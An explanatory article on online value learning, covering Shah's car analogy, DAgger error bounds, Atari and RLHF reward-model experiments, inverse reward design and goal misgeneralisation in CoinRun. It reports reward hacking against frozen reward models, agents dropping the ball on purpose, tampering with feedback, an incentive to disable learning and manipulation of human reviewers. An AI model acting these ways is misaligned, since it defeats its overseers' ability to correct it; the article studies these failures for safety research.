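# Online value learning: AI systems that keep learning what people want as the world changes

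## What online value learning is and the argument for it

Online value learning means updating an AI system's goal from human feedback while the system is acting. More commonly, developers fix the goal beforehand, either by writing it down or by learning it from people's judgements, and don't change it afterwards. A fixed goal is easier to maintain and to test before release. But it fits the situations people had in mind when they chose it, and a system that acts for long enough will encounter others.

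Suppose a firm of thirty people installed an AI assistant last year to run its calendars, answer routine mail and book travel. The developers showed the staff pairs of schedules and draft replies, asked which of each pair was better, and trained a neural network to predict the answers, rather than writing out what a good week looks like. These comparisons are one kind of human feedback, which also includes ratings, corrections and people's reactions during ordinary use. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour, and so defines what a system should aim for. A reward model is a reward function learned from human judgements, as this network was. The developers then trained the assistant's policy, the part that chooses what to do, to earn high scores from the reward model. If nobody has changed the reward model since last year, the assistant has a frozen goal.

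The score is a measurable proxy for what the staff want. Suppose last year's raters tended to pick the schedule with the shorter meetings. A policy that takes this pattern too far will end up booking only ten minutes for the annual budget review, and the predicted score will keep rising while the staff get a worse service. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It can happen even if the office hasn't changed, once the policy has become good at scoring and produces schedules outside the range that the raters compared.

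### Three things that move after training

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. For the assistant, this shift can come from three sources.

The assistant's own behaviour is one source of unfamiliar situations. After each double booking, it has to work from a calendar that no careful secretary would have produced, and the staff never compared schedules for calendars like that. Further training has a similar effect, since a policy that learns to earn higher scores starts to propose things the old one never proposed.

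The surroundings can change as well, as when the firm opens an office in another time zone or its travel agency rewrites the cancellation rules. The assistant can also cause a change itself. Once it runs the calendars well, people stop noting their appointments anywhere else, and the assistant loses the notes it used to work from. A shift that a system causes by its own actions is called auto-induced distribution shift. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, pairs it with another failure, in which a system learned the wrong goal in training and the error shows only when circumstances change.

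What people want also changes. A manager who used to be happy with calls at eight in the morning no longer is after having a child. After letting the assistant write to clients for half a year, the sales team decides it would rather write those letters itself. Nobody could have reported that preference last year, because nobody had tried the alternative.

These changes need different fixes. When behaviour or surroundings change, last year's judgements may all still be true but not cover the new cases. A larger and more varied set of comparisons might have covered them. When wants change, some of the old judgements become false, and collecting more of them last year would not have helped. The firm has to ask people again and stop relying on the old answers.

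### A car without sensors

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the best-known argument for continued feedback in a series of essays on value learning in 2018 and 2019. He asks the reader to imagine programming a car with no sensors to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. In principle, the programmer could compute the whole drive in advance by predicting the weather, the movement of every other car, the friction of each stretch of road and the exact effect of each turn of the wheel, but in practice every such plan contains errors, which build up along the way. A car with sensors needs much less prediction, because it only has to detect that it is off course and steer back.

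Suppose the car has no sensor and slips sideways by up to one centimetre in every metre of road. Over roughly 600 kilometres, slips that all fall on the same side add up to six kilometres. If the car instead has a sensor and steers back, every metre, by a tenth of the offset it measures, the offset x follows the rule xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + wₜ, where the slip wₜ is at most one centimetre. A car that starts in the middle of its lane then never strays more than ten centimetres from it, however long the road. The controller needs no forecast of the slips, only a limit on their size. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such systems, has similar results that are more general. Especially for motion tasks, engineers can build feedback controllers that reach the goal even if an adversary chooses the disturbances, provided these are bounded. A plan without feedback will typically fail under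 some disturbance.

The controller does need an accurate sensor. If the sensor reads five centimetres too far to one side, the car settles five centimetres off centre.

In Shah's comparison, the plan computed before departure stands for a goal learned once and for all. Wind and traffic stand for new technologies and the changes in human values that come with them, and the sensor stands for new information about what people want. He concludes that any proposal for aligning AI systems over the long run needs some way to learn what people want in circumstances radically different from today's.

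### Which systems the argument binds

The conclusion would not apply to a system that had completed ambitious value learning. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah describes this as the attempt to learn one explicit statement of what humans care about, good enough that a system could maximise it in every future situation and do better by people than they would do themselves. He allows the project unlimited computing power, and data from people placed in arbitrary simulated environments with false memories of the lives that brought them there. Under those assumptions, distribution shift is no longer a problem. The system would still have to notice that the manager has had a child, but it would not have to ask anyone what follows from that. The argument from feedback therefore bears only on how likely ambitious value learning is to be completed.

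Those odds look poor. In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai objected that the people in the simulations have distribution shifts of their own. The simulations would not give one consistent answer, because someone given different experiences becomes a different person with different values. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think that every scheme for finding the true human utility function (a single scoring of all outcomes) is doomed.

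Narrow value learning aims only to produce the behaviour people want in some limited domain, with no expectation that this will carry over to new circumstances (Shah, *What is narrow value learning?*, 2019). Its simplest form is imitating a person. Learning from comparisons, as the office assistant did, can go beyond the person's own skill, because people can often judge work that they could not do. Domains range from someone's taste in food to their life goals, and if a domain covers every possible situation, narrow value learning starts to resemble the ambitious kind. Otherwise the learner is reliable only inside its domain, and as the world changes it will face situations outside that domain. Shah thinks nobody can simply extend the domain in advance, because people facing a new situation have often not yet worked out what criteria to judge it by. A system that learns narrowly and acts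 on its own for a long time (Shah had centuries in mind) therefore needs some way to find out when its instructions are out of date.

A system can keep learning what people want without a formal feedback process. An assistant might do so simply because finding out what people want is an effective way to help them. Shah would also accept feedback from simulated or idealised humans, as long as they have experiences like those of real people. The most obvious explicit design keeps updating an estimate of the reward function and always acts on the current estimate, but this gives the system a reason to disable its own learning process.

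Charlie Steiner took the point about simulated people further in a comment on *Human-AI Complementarity*, an essay by Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain, Rory Greig and Shah. Steiner argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's verdict and use the prediction as its feedback. An accurate prediction would make the meeting unnecessary, and a real committee would also be easier to manipulate than a predicted one. Bridgers replied by asking how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. Someone has to compare them with the judgements of actual people, and keep doing so because values change.

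The reply seems right, but it involves a substantial concession. If people only audit the predictions, the amount of live feedback a system needs depends on how fast the predictions go out of date, and nobody knows how fast that is in general.

### The error bounds from imitation learning

The claim that small errors compound without feedback has an exact counterpart in imitation learning, where a learner tries to choose the same actions as an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner trains only on situations the expert encountered, and picks a wrong action in those situations with probability ε. Its total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT². The bound grows with T² because the first mistake can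 happen at any of the T steps and can lead to errors at every later step, since it may put the learner in a situation the expert never encountered and the learner never trained on.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, εT² is 100. Each step adds at most 1 to the loss, so 100 is also the loss from failing at every step, and the bound rules nothing out. The actual loss may be smaller. If any mistake makes every later step fail too, a learner with a 1% chance of error at each step will fail at about 37 of the 100 steps on average.

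Now suppose the learner has error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues prove that its extra cost is then at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Their proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each of the T replacements adds at most u times the chance that the two would have acted differently. With u = 1, the same figures give an extra cost of at most 1, compared with 100 before.

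DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is their procedure for getting a learner into this position. First, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the record. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action. The learner retrains on these labels together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats.

The linear bound depends on several assumptions:

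- An expert is available to label any situation the learner reaches.
- Mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin everything after it, u is itself of order T and the bound goes back to εT².
- The training method is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total loss of a learner compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, and a no-regret method drives the average regret per round towards zero.
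- Some policy within the learner's reach has an error rate as low as ε on the whole collection of situations. This is a harder test than the expert's situations alone, so the comparison of 100 with 1 flatters DAgger a little.

The procedure also needs on the order of uT rounds. Its guarantee includes an added constant and applies to the best policy from those rounds.

Two video games show this mechanism. In a kart-racing game, a learner trained only on a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The learner that copied it often got stuck against the obstacle, because no example showed how to get out. Learners that trained on the situations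 they themselves got into met that position in training and learned to escape.

The same gap appears in current language models. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fix software bugs, with a larger model as the teacher. Their 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of the tasks in a standard test after DAgger-style training and 22.9% after training on the teacher's runs. An 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% and 23.4%, respectively. They also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. When the student trained on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

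The quadratic penalty has since turned out to be less general than it seemed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the error of a learner trained only on situations the expert encountered can also grow linearly with the length of the task. This result requires training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving a low probability to the expert's action. It also requires that the expert is deterministic, that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and that one policy serves for all steps. Under these conditions, having the expert label situations the learner itself reaches does not guarantee any improvement without further assumptions.

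People who give feedback to an office assistant do not meet those conditions, because they act on things the assistant cannot see and are inconsistent. According to results collected in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), error amplification reappears when the learner cannot represent the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who gives a corrupted answer with some fixed probability at each step, while the learner has to match the expert's uncorrupted behavior. From recorded demonstrations alone, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. At a corruption rate of 10%, their formula multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 46,000 for a task of 100 steps and by about 1.75 billion for 200 steps. When the expert labels the situations the learner reaches, the amount grows only with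 the square of the length. For physical control, such as moving a robot arm, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) draws on a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors can compound exponentially whatever the learning procedure.

The case for labels on the learner's own situations still holds, with clearer conditions, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Shah's because all these results assume that the clean expert doesn't change. DAgger never discards a label. If the sales team changes its mind about client letters, the collection will contain contradictory answers to the same question, and a learner that trains on all of them will learn a compromise. Regret is also a weak standard here, since the best fixed policy in hindsight may be a bad one if the right policy changed halfway through. The bounds support the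 argument when the system's own behaviour takes it into new situations, but for changes in what people want, the argument still rests on the comparison with the car.

### What the driver knows and people do not

Shah concedes that the comparison has a large disanalogy. A driver knows where Los Angeles is and only has to stay on the road, whereas people do not fully know their own values and so cannot always give adequate feedback. Somebody therefore has to look after the process by which people find out what they want, which the AI system may itself influence. Inadequate feedback corresponds to the faulty sensor in the car calculation, but it is harder to deal with because nobody can measure the fault against a map.

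Dai suggested a way around this in the same discussion. A system could first learn how people want to live while they work out their values, for instance with safety, company and time to think. It could then learn the rest only from people living that way. Shah replied that this treats people as reliable about how they want their lives to go and possibly mistaken about everything else. He thought this was a better assumption than most. Dai was less sure, and said he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his own life to go.

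A related worry is that people will be unable to judge what advanced systems do, even when they know what they want. Shah's first answer is that if the questions have become too hard for people, the simple parts of the goal are probably already in place and the worst catastrophes averted. But a system could present people with incomprehensible choices long before anyone had settled the simple ones. His second, stronger answer is that more powerful AI will also provide better tools for understanding the questions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes AI assistance for human raters among its methods, but warns that raters given a ready answer and a persuasive explanation may defer to that answer.

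*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tests the second answer with 416 raters and 3,957 questions of the kind that overseers of AI face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. Panels of three raters without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Because the two made different mistakes, someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0%, so combining them could improve accuracy a lot.

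The assistance did not bring the hoped-for improvement. In one arrangement, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. In another, Google's Gemini divided each question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about, and accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Panels did better on questions the models got right, so overall accuracy stayed close to where it had been (61.7% and 64.5%) and would have hidden the problem. Shi and colleagues did not establish that the assistance caused the drop, and they tried only two designs. Still, the assisted raters did worse where the system was wrong, which is where feedback is needed to correct it. All of the study's questions also had an answer key, whereas only the sales team can settle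 whether it wants to write its own letters.

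## Atari agents with frozen and updated reward models

Atari video games make it easy to compare a frozen reward model with an updated one because each game keeps a score. Researchers can hide the score from an agent (the program that plays) during training, then use it to check how well the agent does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. The agents learned what to aim for only from judgements about which of two short clips showed better play.

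### Learning a game from comparisons

Three processes run at the same time:

- The policy plays the game. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves behaviour by trial and error, adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.
- The system picks pairs of clips from this play and asks a person which is better.
- The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the policy starts using the updated version.

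Each clip lasts one to two seconds. People can also call a tie or say they can't tell. If they can't tell, the system drops the pair. The contractors who gave most of the human feedback took three to five seconds per answer.

The reward model gives each moment of play a number. Write R₁ and R₂ for the totals over two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

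This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, P is about 0.73, and totals of 12 and 11 would give the same figure. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes even when the answer is obvious. This assumption lowers the prediction to about 0.71. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. Here it is 0.35 if the person picks the first clip and 1.23 if they pick the second, so an unexpected answer changes the reward model more.

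The reward model consists of three networks, each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons. The system puts their outputs on one scale and averages them. To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, it draws ten times as many as it needs and selects those where the three predictions vary most. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way worked less well than choosing them at random.

In the Atari games, the system requested 500 labels on an untrained policy's play, then about 5,000 more during training at a decreasing rate. It kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that those on new kinds of play would carry enough weight.

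Many of the experiments replaced the person with a program that reads the hidden score and picks the clip with more points. With 3,300 of these synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to agents trained on the real score in BeamRider and Pong. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but never matched the agents trained on the real score.

### Asking every question at the start

To test whether the timing of the questions mattered, Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that asked them all at the beginning of training. It used synthetic labels (700 for each robotics task and 5,000 for each Atari game), so human error cannot explain the result. The paper plots the scores for each task as learning curves without listing final values. It describes this version's performance as poor and uses Pong to show what went wrong.

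In Pong, each player moves a paddle and wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early play captures only part of the true reward.

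An untrained policy misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so its clips contain plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad and very little about scoring. If the reward model ends up giving −1 for each point lost and 0 for everything else, an endless rally and a 21–0 win both earn 0, the highest possible total, so training doesn't favour the win. If the labeller had continued to receive questions, they would have seen clips of rallies next to clips of points won, and could have said which was better.

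Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with the agent's learning. The reasoning is the same as for DAgger, except that people judge the learner's behaviour instead of supplying the right action.

### A finished reward model and a new agent

Clips of an untrained policy are poor training material, so despite the Pong result, a reward model that had also seen good play might be safe to freeze. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games.

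Their agents began by imitating an expert's recorded games and then learned from comparisons, as before. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 on the initial policy's play and 6,300 spread at a declining rate over 50 million steps of training. The feedback could be delayed, and when people did the labelling, new answers arrived about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, already trained on all of its labels, and froze it. They then trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although this agent had a good reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward models were trained alongside them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent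 had engaged in reward hacking, finding behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

A shortage of labels does not explain the difference, because the new agent's reward model had the full set. When the reward model and the policy train together, any exploit that becomes common in the agent's play also appears in the clips, where the labeller can mark it down. The finished model therefore contains corrections for the exploits the first agent found. A new agent learns along a different path and can find others after the labelling has stopped. Some of the loopholes involved timing. The learned reward matched the true score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late.

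Scores also dropped temporarily during joint training, especially with noisy labels, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. That is good evidence for continued feedback, though the collapse happened in only three of the nine games. The researchers had added those three because they are hard to explore.

### What human labellers taught the agents

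Synthetic labels always agree with the true score. Human and synthetic labels gave similar results in most games, but human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Human labels did better only in Beamrider, probably because people rewarded useful steps before those steps earned any points.

In Breakout and Pong, the labellers prioritised hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's own score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. People also mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, which hardly mattered in most games but clearly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. These comparisons are rough because each human-labelled result comes from a single run.

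Continued feedback does not automatically remove errors like these, because each new label can repeat the same preference. Some of them may not be errors, since someone who marks down a death may sincerely want the character to stay alive. Ibarz and colleagues could measure the gap only because the game had an official score to compare with.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) concluded from both sets of experiments, which they called preliminary, that nobody can correct the loopholes an agent discovers in its reward model if the user gives no further feedback. Feedback during training keeps the reward model fitted to the situations the agent is in. Ideally, they wrote, the agent should help decide when it needs feedback, for example by estimating its own uncertainty, since timely feedback could otherwise demand far too much work from the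 user. They also distinguished flaws in the reward model from tampering, where an agent interferes with the feedback itself or with the code that computes the reward. Preventing tampering may require more secure software and hardware, because a more accurate reward model does not stop it.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Developers train chatbots in much the same way, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the language model as the policy. In the standard version, however, people compare only answers from an early policy, and the reward model stays frozen while the policy continues to train.

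In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

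They describe the results in terms of a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the initial policy. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score then follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the gain wears off. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score rises to 1 at d = 2 and is back where it started at d = 4, while the proxy's score is still going up. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

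They attribute most of the fall to distribution shift, as when the office assistant cut meetings shorter than any the raters had compared. More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the effect. The models belonged to the GPT-3 family and are long out of date, but later work still starts from these curves.

Gao and colleagues also predicted how much fresh feedback would help. Suppose developers split the same total distance into k rounds and train a new reward model on new labels before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score rises by βd log k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from eight to sixteen. They did not test this prediction. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran repeated rounds with simulated preferences and found that overoptimisation tended to decrease from one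 round to the next. But with some methods of initialising the policy in each round, the policy often failed to recover from overoptimisation in an early round.

Collecting many more labels at the start looks like a weak substitute for collecting them during training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the rater. The best true score that a policy could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root increases by only about 40% when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold. However, all the comparisons were between answers from one fixed policy, so the experiment does not show how much more the same number of labels would achieve if collected during training.

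### Reusing the old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that a frozen reward model is statistically inconsistent for later policies, meaning that its estimate does not approach the right value even with unlimited data from the early policy. A reward model generally cannot match people's judgements everywhere, so training finds the best compromise for the early policy's answers. A later policy writes different answers, for which another compromise would be better.

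To fix this, they retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving each comparison a new weight. The weight depends on how much more likely the current policy is than the early one to write each of the two answers. If it is twice as likely to write one and three times as likely to write the other, the comparison counts six times. The policy then trains against the new reward model, and the cycle repeats without anyone having to label new data.

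Ackermann and colleagues tested this mainly on summarising posts, and counted how often a gold reward model scored the policy's summary higher than a reference summary. This win rate rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% after three rounds for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 64.9% to 79.8% for one with 6.9 billion. On a chatbot task the gains were only about three percentage points. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as rater and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

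Much of the improvement may not come from reweighting. RLHF normally penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point, and this method moves that reference point forward each time it retrains the reward model. In a separate comparison with one run per version, standard training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The experiments also reweighted only very mildly. Raw weights vary so much that they make training noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which on its own would turn a weight of a million into about 1.01. The argument for why a frozen reward model goes wrong is convincing, but the experiments are weaker evidence that reweighting fixes it.

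### Fresh feedback in words

Another option is to learn more from each new judgement. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, had an expert score each sampled answer and write a critique of it. A smaller model learned from the critiques and graded the policy's answers during training. In their most successful design, the grader received new critiques of the policy's latest answers every few hundred training steps.

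The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. They compared each result with the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which used on the order of 100,000 graded samples. Training against a grader that never received expert feedback achieved 8% of that improvement for Qwen3-8B and 39% for Haiku 4.5. When the grader was repeatedly updated with expert feedback, Qwen3-8B achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert samples than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. Haiku 4.5 achieved all of it with ten times fewer.

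The savings depended on the critiques. When the grader learned only from the expert's numerical scores, each update realigned it with the expert, but the policy overoptimised again within 200 steps. Ye and Benton also found overoptimisation hard to reverse, which fits the failed recoveries that Wolf and colleagues saw. Ye and Benton's expert was a stronger language model rather than a person, and they ran each method only once or twice on two tasks, so the exact ratios may not carry over to human experts.

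*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) provides direct evidence that updating a reward model can fail. In training for clinical counselling and creative writing, retraining the reward model on known exploits did not prevent reward hacking. Separate penalties, which the system discovered and updated while the policy trained, did reduce it, although they too could address an exploit only after it had appeared. The success of updated feedback in Atari games therefore does not guarantee success in language models.

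### A goal that stayed the same

In all of these experiments, only the agent's behaviour shifted. The rules of Pong and the value of a point stayed the same, the gold reward models stayed fixed, and Ye and Benton used the same expert model throughout each task. Each update was therefore a better approximation to a fixed target, and every old label remained correct, which is why Ackermann and colleagues could reuse the old labels.

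The labelling schedules also rely on this. Enduro is a racing game, and Christiano and colleagues trained one agent to overtake other cars and another to keep level with them. Suppose the labellers in Ibarz and colleagues' experiment had switched from the first goal to the second halfway through training. Because the rate of questions falls over time, they would already have given about 5,200 of the 6,800 labels, all favouring overtaking. The reward model draws on old and new labels equally, so even at the end of training the outdated labels would outnumber the roughly 1,600 new ones by more than three to one.

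## Agents whose learned goal fails in an unfamiliar environment

In the Atari and chatbot experiments, only the agents' behaviour changed, but an agent's surroundings can change too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach targets across open land. She expects grass and dirt, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and writes a reward function that favours short trips and staying off the grass. When the robot comes to lava, the perception system gives it an arbitrary label, the reward function gives that label an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive straight in.

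### A written reward as evidence

Alice's reward function is reliable for grass but not for lava, because the places she had in mind contained no lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function that better produces the behavior she really wants in the environment she has in mind. Their method, inverse reward design, uses this assumption to infer the true reward from the written function and that environment.

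In their model, each trip has a list of features φ, such as the number of grass, dirt and lava cells it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the reward for a trip is w·φ, the sum of each count times its weight. If w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote and M for the environment she had in mind, the probability that w is the true list of weights is

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

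Here P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees the reward Alice wrote, and φ̃ is the average feature list of the trips that her reward produces in M. The product w·φ̃ is how good those trips would be if w were correct. A larger β means assuming a more skilful designer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have written, so a candidate w becomes more probable only if her actual choice scores better under it than the alternatives.

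Suppose Alice could have written only two reward functions, one that sends the robot along a dirt path and one that sends it across the grass, and she wrote the first. If grass is bad, the dirt trip is worth 2 and the grass trip 0. If grass is harmless, the dirt trip is worth 0 and the grass trip 1, because it is shorter. With β = 1, the probability that Alice would write the dirt-path function is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, if grass is bad and 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, if it is harmless. A robot that initially considered the two cases equally likely would now assign a 77% probability to grass being bad.

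No trip in M crosses lava, so lava's weight always multiplies a count of zero. Unless the robot's prior links lava to some other terrain, the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

That uncertainty can change the robot's route. Suppose a short cut across three lava cells saves five steps, each worth 1. The written reward gives lava a value of 0, so a robot that takes it literally expects to gain 5 and drives across. A robot that thinks lava's true value is equally likely to be 0, −1 or −10 per cell expects to lose 11 by crossing three cells. Its expected gain from the short cut is 5 − 11 = −6, so it goes around.

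Averaging does not always keep the robot off the lava. If the possible values are −10, 0 and 10, the average is 0 and the robot drives across again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions. The worst case here is 5 − 30 = −25, so the robot stays off the lava. But they point out that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice had never considered gold.

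### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava, and the written reward gave that feature an arbitrary weight. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every cell on the designer's map, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design went onto the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

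A more realistic version had no feature that marked lava. The robot saw each cell as 50 numbers, and the researchers fitted the written reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and targets. The robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the three familiar types, because it could mistake lava for a target, and the robot then had no sign that the cell was unfamiliar.

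Inverse reward design identifies where a written reward stops being informative, but it can't supply the missing value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to finding it. Assistance games, formal models in which a machine serves a person's goal while uncertain what that goal is, give the machine a reason to ask. Inverse reward design also requires the true reward to be among the candidates the robot considers. If the features were just the colour values of each cell, there might be no list of weights that describes what Alice wants.

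### The coin at the end of the level

Alice's reward function was incomplete, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct one. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

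The main example is CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the character could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

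Langosco and colleagues separate this failure from plain incompetence by testing whether an agent's path is better explained by a mixture of agents that each seek some goal or by a mixture of policies that seek nothing in particular. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent earns little reward in the new environment, but the goal-seeking explanation fits its path better. In a small grid world, one policy walked to the spot where the goal had been in training, and they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was seeking a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. Goal misgeneralisation is potentially worse than incompetence because the agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

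The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through that wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. The part of the agent that chose its moves had therefore learned a different proxy for getting the coin than the critic had.

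### How much variety is enough

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. Agents trained this way went for coins anywhere in the level.

Agents in some other environments needed more varied training levels. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse had to find cheese that was initially always near the upper right corner. As they gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three mazes of their own and varied the share of levels in which the right and wrong goals called for different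 behavior, including shares well below 2%. With standard training, the wrong goal persisted in two of the mazes until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough.

The training data also has to vary in the right way. CoinRun's levels had many different layouts, but the coin was always at the end, so the agent had no way to learn whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level. Likewise, thousands of varied schedules from a firm with one office would not teach its assistant how to handle a second time zone.

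### Why training shows no error

The intended reward gives 10 points for getting the coin, while a proxy would give 10 points for reaching the end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, every policy scores the same under both. The training scores therefore cannot distinguish the two goals, and new levels of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Which goal the network learns then depends on which is easier for it to learn.

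In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Nothing in its training makes this a mistake, and only the designer knows whether the colour or the shape mattered.

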